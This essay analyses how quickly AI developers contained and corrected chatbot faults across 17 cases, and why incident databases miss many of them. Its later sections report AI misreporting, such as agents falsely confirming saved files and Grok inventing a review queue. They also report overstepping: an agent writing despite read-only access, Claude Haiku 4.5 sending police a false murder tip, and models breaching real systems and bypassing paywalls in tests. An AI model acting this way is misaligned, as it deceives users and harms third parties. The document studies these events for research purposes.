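Anthropic published its post-mortem on April 23, 50 days after the first change, when it had already fixed all three faults. In 2025, too, the full explanation came after the fixes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then described some of the changes as improvements for users. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The lower effort setting and the deletion of old reasoning would both have saved some, but they would also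 have made Claude faster, as Anthropic intended, so the changes alone are not enough to tell whether saving computing power was a motive. Anthropic has said that it never degrades its models on purpose.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3 percent figure covers only the effect of the length limit on one test, so the two numbers do not contradict each other. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. Because this compares two models, it is little help in judging whether Claude Code got worse in March.

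### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI noticed within weeks that its models were mentioning goblins unusually often, but a correction had to wait for new training. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

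The company did not find this especially alarming at the time. A rise of 175 percent meant the word appeared 2.75 times as often, but a rare word can still be rare after such an increase. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless and could even be charming. Only the repetition was objectionable, and a reader might never notice it in a single conversation.

References to goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy," instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

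The Nerdy prompt accounted for part of the habit, and OpenAI traced the rest to training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal, which was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined.

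OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from answers without that prompt. Every personality uses the same weights, the numbers that produce the model's answers, so training that strengthens a habit under one prompt can also strengthen it under the others. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin tripled from 2 to 6 percent, for example, the share of ordinary answers with one might triple from 0.02 to 0.06 percent.

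Training can then reinforce the habit. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Once some of those examples mention goblins, the next model learns to treat the word as part of normal good writing, even if it never sees the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

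OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests this explanation. The parallel rise during training fits it, but something else could have increased both kinds of answer. GPT-5.5 provides stronger support, because OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model and its rate of goblin mentions was still higher than GPT-5.4's.

### Waiting for the next model

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These two changes addressed the cause, but they could help only models it had not yet trained, and OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 still had the habit when OpenAI released it on April 23, more than five weeks after retiring Nerdy.

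A rollback, which had removed GPT-4o's April update within days, was a poor option here. Goblin metaphors had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, so returning to a version from before the rise would have given up several generations of improvements. OpenAI could have delayed GPT-5.5 to retrain it, but that would have been hard to justify for a harmless metaphor.

OpenAI contained GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in Codex, where employees had noticed it as soon as they tested the model, by adding an instruction. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on April 28. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found it in a public file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub.

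OpenAI therefore took roughly four months, from November to mid-March, to find the source of the goblins and withdraw the personality that produced most of them. On April 29, at least 150 days after OpenAI first measured the rise, its newest model still relied on an instruction to suppress them. OpenAI's explanation that day included a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

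## What explains the difference between hours and months?

The 17 faults below come from 12 incidents at five companies, and the developers took from a few hours to more than six months to deal with them. "None" means the developer apparently never took that step, and "unknown" means the available sources do not establish the date. A range means sources disagree or the fix arrived in stages.

| Fault | Layer at fault | Onset | First public report | Acknowledgment | Containment | Durable correction | Days from onset to containment / correction |
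|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility (2023) | Probably weights | Feb 7 or earlier | Nov 23, 2022 | Feb 15 | Feb 17 | Unknown | 10 or more / unknown |
| GPT-4's "lazy" answers (2023) | Probably weights | Unknown | Nov 28 | Dec 7 | None | Jan 25, 2024 | None / 58 or more |
| Gemini's pictures of people (2024) | Probably prompt | Feb 1 | Feb 20 | Feb 21 | Feb 22 | Aug 28 | 21 / 209 |
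| GPT-4o's tendency to flatter (2025) | Weights | By Feb 12 | By Feb 12 | Feb 12 | Unknown | Partial on Aug 7 | Unknown / 176 or more |
| GPT-4o's April update (2025) | Weights | Apr 24 | Apr 25 | Apr 25 | Apr 27 | Apr 29 | 3 / 5 |
| Grok ignoring sources on Musk and Trump (2025) | Prompt | Unknown | By Feb 24 | By Feb 24 | None | By Feb 24 | None / unknown |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies (2025) | Prompt | May 14 | May 14 | May 15 | May 14 | By May 21 | Under 1 / 7 or fewer |
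| Grok's undressing replies (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | May 6 | None | May 7 or 8 | None | Unknown / none |
| Grok's extremist posts (2025) | Serving code | Jul 7 | Jul 8 | Jul 8 or 9 | Jul 8 | By Jul 11 | Under 1 / 4 or fewer |
| Grok's image edits (2025–26) | Feature | Dec 25, 2025 | By Jan 2, 2026 | None | Jan 8 and 14, 2026 | Unknown | 14 or 20 / unknown |
| Claude's misrouted requests (2025) | Serving code | Aug 5 | Late Aug | Sep 9 | None | Sep 4 to 18 | None / 30 to 44 |
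| Claude's corrupted output (2025) | Settings | Aug 25 | Late Aug | Aug 29 | None | Aug 28 to Sep 2 | None / 3 to 8 |
| Claude's word selection (2025) | Serving code | Aug 25 or 26 | Unknown | Sep 9 | None | Sep 4 to 12 | None / 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code's lower effort (2026) | Settings | Mar 4 | Early Mar | Apr 23 | None | Apr 7 | None / 34 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning (2026) | Serving code | Mar 26 | Unknown | Apr 23 | None | Apr 10 | None / 15 |
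| Claude Code's length limit (2026) | Prompt | Apr 16 | Unknown | Apr 23 | None | Apr 20 | None / 4 |
| GPT-5 models' goblin metaphors (2025–26) | Weights | By Nov 2025 | Unknown | Apr 29, 2026 | Mid-Mar 2026 | Unknown | About 120 / 150 or more |

The Gemini case starts on February 1 because Google announced image generation that day, according to its *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). It is less certain whether the fault was in the model's weights or its instructions. Google's explanation mentioned only "tuning," but Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that the chatbot rewrote users' requests to make the pictures more diverse, which would put the fault in the instructions.

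### What the developer has to change

Whether the fault lay in the prompt or in the model's weights explains the shortest and longest correction times fairly well. Grok's "white genocide" replies came from a prompt and stopped in under a day, and Anthropic removed a harmful prompt instruction from Claude Code in 4 days. Two habits that OpenAI had trained into its models' weights, the goblin habit and GPT-4o's underlying tendency to flatter, lasted 150 days or more.

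Other cases do not follow this order. Anthropic took 34 days to restore Claude Code's reasoning effort, which it could have done by changing one setting, while OpenAI replaced a whole set of weights in 5 days. Faults in serving code lasted from 16 hours (Grok's extremist posts) to 30 days or more (Claude's misrouted requests).

Gemini fits this explanation worst. If Platformer is right about the rewriting, Google could have edited the faulty instructions in minutes, yet it kept pictures of people turned off for 188 days. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, because the system had to depict both the past and the present accurately. Instructions that take minutes to edit can therefore take much longer to get right. Google also changed more than the instructions. According to its *New in Gemini*,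 it brought the function back with a new image model, better evaluations and adversarial testing, and Gemini still refused to draw minors or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

Developers do not always agree on which layer is at fault. On July 11, 2025, xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts on revived code. The next day, according to Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was entering the underlying model. On July 15, xAI announced that it had changed the prompts of Grok 4, its newest model. Willison (2025) noted that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. If Musk was right, removing the old code took away a trigger but left the tendency in place, so July 11 is too early to count as the date of a lasting correction.

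Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied this kind of dispute on a larger scale. They read bug reports from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and from two toolkits for building agents, and kept 255 in which the fault appeared only when code mishandled a particular answer from the model. Developers merged a code fix in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In 116 they joined the discussion without settling where the repair belonged, and in 38 they did not join it.

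In one of these cases, a user complained that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file, and suggested that the code should check a file's version before editing it. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem needed fixing in the model. The developer therefore partly decides which layer to treat as at fault, and choosing the model usually means waiting for more training. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long repairs took, and they left out reports that drew little discussion, which probably include many problems that were easy to fix.

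The speed of a correction depends more on whether the developer has a good earlier version to return to than on how easily the faulty layer can be changed. Developers corrected four faults for all users within about a week: GPT-4o's April update, Grok's two episodes of extreme text and Claude Code's length limit. In each case the developer could return to a version that had worked acceptably. Developers had no such version for Gemini's pictures, the goblins or GPT-4o's tendency to flatter, and all three faults lasted 150 days or more.

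An earlier version helps only if the developer decides to use it. Claude Code's old effort setting was available throughout the 34 days. X could have returned to its pre-Christmas product by removing the image-editing button. Ars Technica blamed GPT-4 Turbo for lazy answers, and OpenAI presumably still had the previous version of GPT-4, but it waited for a newer one.

The definition of durable correction also explains part of the fit. When Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, it partly returned Gemini to its state in January 2024, before it could generate pictures. That counts as containment because users lost a function, whereas OpenAI's return to an older GPT-4o counts as correction. Under this definition, a developer can hardly ever correct a new feature by returning to an earlier version.

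### How easily people can see the fault

People tend to notice a fault quickly when one screenshot can show it. Single posts exposed Grok's extreme text and GPT-4o's flattery in April, and the developers contained each fault within 3 days of its onset. Claude's misrouted requests, lower effort and lost reasoning became clear only across many answers, as did the goblins, and each of these faults lasted at least 15 days.

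How easily a screenshot could show the problem does not explain every case. The forum complaint about Bing Chat quoted the chatbot's hostile replies, but Microsoft did not restrict the product for another 86 days. Grok posted its edited images in public, and X took 14 days to limit them. Claude's corrupted output, which could put Thai words in an English answer, continued in one model for 8 days. Anthropic removed Claude Code's length limit in 4 days, although the loss of quality was too small for a screenshot to show.

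Chen and colleagues found that the most common symptom, in 108 of their 255 cases, was a silent error, in which the agent gives a fluent but wrong answer and nothing warns the user. Codex accounted for 56 of these and had only 2 crashes. In one silent error, Codex described running a series of checks in a browser's developer tools, although the user had never given it access to them. Only the log of its actions could show that the checks had not happened.

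Silent errors came mostly from models that ignored instructions or made up statements. Developers merged a code fix in 12 of the 87 cases with those two causes (14 percent), compared with 50 of the other 168 (30 percent). They also blamed the model in 31 percent of the 87 cases, but in only 7 percent of the rest. These faults may be slower to repair because they are hard to see or because developers thought they needed a better model, and these counts cannot separate the two explanations.

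How much the share of affected traffic matters to correction time is easiest to judge in Claude's routing bug, because the share changed while the bug stayed the same. Anthropic did not find the bug during the 24 days when it affected under 1 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, but deployed a fix 6 days after the share began to rise on August 29, 2025.

The share of users or conversations affected predicts correction time much less well when comparing different faults. Bing Chat's fault appeared in long conversations, and most were short, yet Microsoft capped conversation length within 10 days of opening the preview. Claude Code's lower default effort lasted 34 days, even though it affected everyone who kept the default, which was most users. Developers respond to complaints, and the number of complaints depends on how obvious a fault is as well as how many people encounter it.

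### A simple model of detection

The number of complaints can strongly affect how long a company takes to notice a fault. Suppose a company receives *B* complaints on an ordinary day and a fault adds *R* more each day. After *t* days, the company expects *Bt* ordinary complaints plus *Rt* from the fault.

If people complain independently of one another, the ordinary total varies by chance, typically by about √(*Bt*). The company takes the extra complaints seriously once they reach *z* times that amount, where a higher *z* means fewer false alarms. Setting *Rt* equal to *z*√(*Bt*) and solving for *t* gives

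*t* = *z*²*B* / *R*²

If users make 1,000 ordinary complaints a day (*B* = 1,000) and a fault stands out once its complaints reach three times the chance variation in ordinary ones (*z* = 3), a fault that adds 20 complaints a day stands out after 22.5 days. By then it has added 450 complaints to about 22,500 ordinary ones, whose chance variation is about 150. A fault that adds 200 a day stands out after 0.225 days (under 6 hours). Ten times as many complaints make detection a hundred times faster, so a fairly modest difference in how annoying a fault is can make detection take weeks instead of hours.

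These numbers are invented, but the formula helps explain some real cases. Developers can detect a distinctive symptom sooner because fewer ordinary complaints resemble it. If only 10 complaints on an ordinary day mention foreign characters, 20 extra ones stand out within hours, but the same 20 would take weeks to notice among 1,000 complaints of every kind. Unrelated problems delay detection by adding complaints, and in the formula, doubling the ordinary complaints doubles the time to detection. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said the company already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August 2025, according to InfoQ.

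By the same formula, faults can take longer to detect when a release is gradual. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. Suppose the fault that adds 200 complaints a day reaches only 5 percent of users, and so adds 10. That group makes about 50 ordinary complaints a day, so the fault takes 4.5 days to stand out. If nobody records which version each person was using, the 10 extra complaints have to be detected among 1,000, which takes 90 days. A gradual rollout still harms far fewer people, but it gives an early warning only if the company sorts complaints by version.

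The model is an illustration, and it fails in several situations:

- The ordinary level may be uncertain. Complaints rise and fall with news, outages and new releases. If a company can predict its usual level only to within 2 percent, 20 extra complaints in 1,000 never stand out, however long it waits.
- Complaints may not be independent. When one post goes viral, thousands of people go looking for the same fault. Gemini's image feature drew little attention for almost three weeks and then a flood of posts, a pattern that depends on who noticed the fault and how many followers they had.
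- A new product has no ordinary day. Microsoft had no normal level of complaints to compare with when it opened Bing Chat's preview.
- Noticing a fault does not identify its cause, as Anthropic found when complaints about Claude jumped in August 2025.

### Whether the company wants to change it

Outside pressure could explain the cases in which a developer restricted a product. Microsoft capped Bing Chat the day after the New York Times column, and X blocked undressing requests a day or two after 404 Media reported them. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people as the story was becoming political. Platformer describes a New York Post cover and a post by House Republicans captioned "Joe Biden's America."

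Pressure explains much less about repairs. Gemini's pictures stayed off for six months after the pause. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins by mid-March 2026, before the public took much interest. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces an April 28 post about the instruction that banned goblins, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Publicity may have hastened the explanation, but the company had already done most of the work.

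Grok's image edits are the worst fit for the idea that pressure speeds up fixes. They brought in the French government, Ofcom and California's attorney general, the heaviest official pressure on any of these products, yet xAI took longer to contain them than any of Grok's text faults. Slow fixes can also increase the pressure, because they give regulators more time to act.

A developer's own view of the behavior often determines when it starts work on a correction. In February 2025, xAI quickly reversed the prompt line that protected Musk and Trump, and Babuschkin disowned it, saying an employee had made the change without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). Users could read Grok's prompt at the time, so they reported the cause along with the symptom.

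Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic executives instead attributed early complaints about Claude Code to two deliberate changes, made to reduce delays and in response to feedback about usage, and said the public list of updates had mentioned both. A company that regards a behavior as a choice tends to answer complaints by explaining the choice. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, and X warned users about illegal requests.

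But admitting a fault does not guarantee a quick repair. Google conceded within a day that Gemini's pictures were wrong, and OpenAI wrote 9 days after the first dated complaint that GPT-4's laziness was unintentional, though both corrections took months. Outsiders also know a company's view only from its statements, and a company may be more willing to call something a fault when it is easy to fix. In that case, the ease of the repair would explain both the admission and the speed.

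### Comparisons within one company

Comparing faults at the same company removes some differences, such as its size and its willingness to publish dates.

OpenAI trained both GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins into its models through reward signals that favored a style. It corrected the flattery in 5 days, but the goblins were still present after 150, so the layer where the behavior arose cannot explain the difference. The flattery came from an April update that had a release date and an earlier version to return to, and anyone could see the effect in one answer. The goblins "crept in subtly" over several models, in OpenAI's words, without the sudden change in a test score that usually points to a cause. They were also far less harmful, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

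The April update and GPT-4o's older tendency to flatter make a closer comparison, because they involve the same model, behavior and layer. OpenAI reversed the sudden increase in flattery in 5 days but took at least 176 days to reduce the older tendency. The harm was similar in kind, so this pair is better evidence that having an acceptable earlier version makes the difference. However, the older flattery was milder, which may have made it seem less urgent.

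xAI contained Grok's extremist posts in 16 hours and its image edits in 14 to 20 days, although both were public and easy to switch off. The main difference was the company's attitude, since it disowned the posts and was promoting the editing feature. Timing may have contributed too, because the button appeared on Christmas Day and many staff were probably away.

The three Claude Code faults are the closest comparison, since Anthropic introduced all of them into one product within six weeks. They lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. An earlier version was available each time, and none of the faults showed up clearly in a single answer, so neither factor can explain the differences. The layer doesn't explain them either, because the simplest change, restoring a setting, took longest, measured from onset. The share of users affected also fails to explain them. The lower effort setting affected most users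 and lasted longest, although more affected users should have meant more complaints and a faster correction.

Anthropic's attitude explains why the effort setting took longer to correct than the reasoning bug, which nobody had intended. It does not explain why the reasoning bug took 15 days to correct and the length limit only 4. Engineers were already investigating complaints when the length limit was introduced, which helped them correct it sooner. None of the six explanations covers cases where the search for one fault speeds up the correction of the next.

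### What a dozen incidents cannot show

The explanations overlap too much to measure their separate effects. GPT-4o's tendency to flatter and the goblins were both in the weights, built up gradually and had no good earlier version to restore. If these features always occurred together, analysis could not show which caused the delay.

A regression, the usual way to separate such effects statistically, would give precise-looking figures that mean very little. Six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, and there are only 12 incidents, five of them Grok's. Five of the 17 faults have no date of full correction, and leaving them out would remove some of the longest-lasting. Faults within one incident are also not independent, as the Claude Code faults show.

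With so few incidents, an explanation can also fit by luck. An explanation that labeled each incident "fast" or "slow" by coin toss would be right for at least 9 of 12 incidents about 7 percent of the time. Among six such explanations, the chance that at least one does this well is more than one in three.

Hindsight makes it even more likely that the explanation fits these cases by luck. People have to judge whether flattery is obvious in one answer, or whether an older model is good enough to bring back, and everyone who has judged these cases already knew how long they lasted. Knowing that a fault took months to correct makes it easier to call the fault subtle. A fairer test would classify new incidents on the day of the first public report, predict how long each will take to correct, and compare the predictions with what happened.

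## Which incidents never enter the comparison?

The comparison leaves out faults that nobody noticed, that nobody blamed on a chatbot or coding assistant, or that nobody wrote about in English. If those faults typically ended sooner or later than the included ones, the range from hours to months partly reflects which faults attract attention.

### From a fault to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Deepa Gupta's November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's forum, about the chatbot that became Bing Chat, nearly dropped out at several of them.

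| Filter | What has to happen | The 2022 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | Gupta saw the hostile replies in a single conversation |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes the harm as an AI failure | A Microsoft support representative was unsure whether the post concerned Bing |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The forum has since disappeared, but an archived copy remains |
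| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Nobody publicized the thread for almost three months |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A database built from news had nothing to pick up until February 2023 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | Rudeness to one user is a borderline case of harm |

The complaint survived because Bing Chat became famous and people went looking for its history.

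Small disadvantages at each filter compound because the chances multiply. If one kind of incident has a 90 percent chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 50 percent chance, about 53 percent of the first kind reach the database but only 1.6 percent of the second, a 34-fold difference. This calculation assumes that the filters act independently, but in practice a single news story can get an incident through several at once.

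Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic incidents to be the most likely to be recorded, especially when AI is plainly responsible and the victims are outspoken English speakers using a consumer product. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral, followed by a company statement. Bing Chat, Gemini and Grok fit that description almost exactly. They give biased algorithms exposed by lawsuits a moderate chance of being recorded.

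At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. A chatbot could easily have a similar fault, such as giving slightly worse medical answers in Swahili for four months until the developer happened to release a new model. Nobody, including the developer, would know when the fault began or ended.

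The scope filter would exclude many of the faults in the comparison. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Eight of the 17 faults are lapses of quality or style, such as goblin metaphors and half-finished tables, which probably don't meet that definition. They are in the comparison because users complained about them at length and the developers replied.

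### How the databases fill up

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD monitor is larger partly because software compiles it. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model classifies each group as an incident or not. The system works in four-day windows, so it may count a later article about an old event as a new incident. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom submit an article they happened to read, and human editors review each submission. Since 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, the interests of a small group strongly affect its contents. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one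 prolific contributor said they stop looking for reports on an incident when new articles add nothing interesting or they run out of time.

More entries do not necessarily mean more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for chatbots that encouraged self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general, three separate cases remained.

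They also roughly estimated that this happened in about 4 million conversations in 2025. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests, which fell from about 60 percent before August 2025 to 8 percent from October.

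The estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI measured those shares on deliberately challenging conversations, and most real ones may be easier. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the true number would be 40,000 conversations, while one database has three cases and the other has 12 entries. Incident databases are therefore nearly useless for counting this kind of failure, though they do show that it happens.

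### How rarely developers respond

Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 news reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from an organization responsible for the system. Only 48 incidents, or 5 percent, had a tagged response.

Even that figure is too high, because only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that the developer or operator volunteered, including Microsoft's post about its Tay chatbot and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures. Most of the others quoted spokespeople answering journalists or described how victims, schools and lawmakers reacted.

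The response rate varied with who had built and run the system. One organization did both in 45 percent of incidents, as all five companies in the comparison do. These made up only 33 percent of incidents with a tagged response, so about 16 of 433, or just under 4 percent, had one. Incidents with no known developer or operator made up 9.4 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with a response, so about 14 of 90 had one. Most were deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the developer or operator, since nobody knew whom to ask. Richards and colleagues found no response from the model's developer when another business had built its product on a large company's language model.

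By contrast, developers acknowledged 15 of the 17 faults in the comparison. The 5 percent figure understates how often companies speak up, because editors can tag only the reports that somebody submits. Still, poor tagging is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The comparison requires dates, which mostly come from developers' own statements, so the comparison strongly favors faults that a developer was willing to discuss.

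Companies report few incidents under stock-market rules. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. A post-mortem on a company's blog would presumably not count as a report in that study. The companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67 percent of the incidents where a system had failed or come under attack, but for only 2 percent of those involving broader social harms, such as damage to public information. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and many harms to users or bystanders never become a cost to the company.

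### Harms without a sudden event

Databases also tend to leave out harms that build up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar catalog, AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that the event is "sudden," so a harm with no single triggering event is unlikely to appear in either.

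Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. Researchers read each report and recorded the main harm to the child. Sexualized depictions accounted for 316 incidents, sexual exploitation for 131, and addiction or compulsive use for only 79.

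Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most. Dependence on a chatbot, or gradual persuasion by one, builds up in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how many cases go unreported, which would take an independent count such as a survey of children. Some harms on their list, including desensitization, had no cases. Perhaps nobody reported them, but each incident received only one code for harm to the individual, so a lesser harm in the same incident would also go uncounted.

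Jiao and colleagues give the example of a 14-year-old who talked for months with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and then died by suicide. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. The case became news because of the death. Without it, the slow harm of the preceding months would probably have left no public record.

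GPT-4o already tended to flatter before the April 2025 update made it so obvious. Without that update, the tendency might have faded with the next model and never entered the comparison.

### Searching social media instead of the news

Researchers can also collect incidents from users' own evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for signs of "scheming," in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its users or developers do not share. It also counted related behavior, such as ignoring an explicit instruction.

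The study collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with misbehavior or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95 percent as clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

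The researchers checked the model's scoring on 52 posts that two people had also rated. Agreement was 0.77 between the model and the reviewers' consensus, and 0.70 between the two reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, although 52 posts is a small sample.

Most of the incidents were minor and involved software agents. One coding agent twice confirmed that it had saved a user's files when it had not, and the user lost the data. Another recognized that it had read-only access and wrote a file anyway. Newspapers seldom cover such failures, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found.

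One excluded incident involves Grok, a chatbot in the comparison. Over several months, Grok told a user that their proposed edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, were in a review queue, and it gave ticket numbers and deadlines. No such queue existed. Grok admitted this when the user confronted it, although a chatbot's admission is weak evidence. If the account is right, the fault lasted for months, but it has no known start or correction, so the time to correct it cannot be calculated.

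Searching X biases the sample. Many of its users are programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably overrepresented and ordinary chatbot conversations underrepresented. Employees often cannot share what happens at work. The method also requires a screenshot or a shared conversation, so it would miss faults that show up only across thousands of answers, such as Claude's misrouted requests. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, so some may be ordinary mistakes.

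The method finds incidents much sooner than a database, where entries may take weeks or months to appear. It does not measure how long incidents lasted, because a post shows only when one user ran into the behavior, which may have begun long before and continued long after. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from worse behavior rather than wider use or more thorough reporting.

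### Why the best-dated faults are the ones developers could explain

Allmendinger and colleagues found no reported start date for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to company filings. Chatbot faults are especially hard for people outside the company to date.

Developers supplied the onset date for nine of the 17 faults in the comparison, mostly in post-mortems. The nine are GPT-4o's April update, Grok's "white genocide" replies and extremist posts, and the six faults in Claude and Claude Code. Developers corrected all nine within 44 days of onset. Of the other eight, four took at least 58 days to correct, and the remaining four have no measurable interval from onset to correction.

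Companies' publishing habits probably explain part of this split. Anthropic published both of its post-mortems after it had fixed the faults, and xAI explained the extremist posts after removing the old code. A company that is still searching for a cause has little to publish, and it may never find out the cause if its next model happens to remove the fault. Slow and unexplained faults are therefore less likely to get precise dates.

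But the nine faults may also have been short-lived because they started with an identifiable change that engineers could reverse, whether or not the company published anything. There are too few cases to tell how much of the split comes from selection and how much from faults that were easier to fix.

Two cases are hard to classify. Google explained the errors in Gemini's pictures of people within a day of pausing the feature but took months to restore it, and OpenAI explained its models' goblin metaphors while its newest model was still using them.

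A post-mortem also covers only the problems that the company considers faults. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's decline leaves out the February changes that Stella Laurenzo of AMD blamed. Such omissions could shift the typical interval, depending on how many faults are missing and how long they lasted.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

A developer can also discover events that nobody outside the company has noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes events from testing and internal use. They do not belong in the comparison because they did not arise in a public product, but they show how late a company can find a problem when there are no users to complain.

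In the best-known case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. On July 18, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

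A spam filter caught an AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police had no reason to contact Anthropic, and the test had no user who might have objected, so complaints could not have exposed the incident.

Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip and two days before the company published its report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." They put the delay at two months, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports, but 81 days is closer to three.

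On July 30, Anthropic announced that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The false tip was 12 days old when Anthropic announced these results, but the review presumably did not cover it because it came from a different kind of test.

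The October report also describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to get data that a site charged for. Anthropic has contained the problem by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

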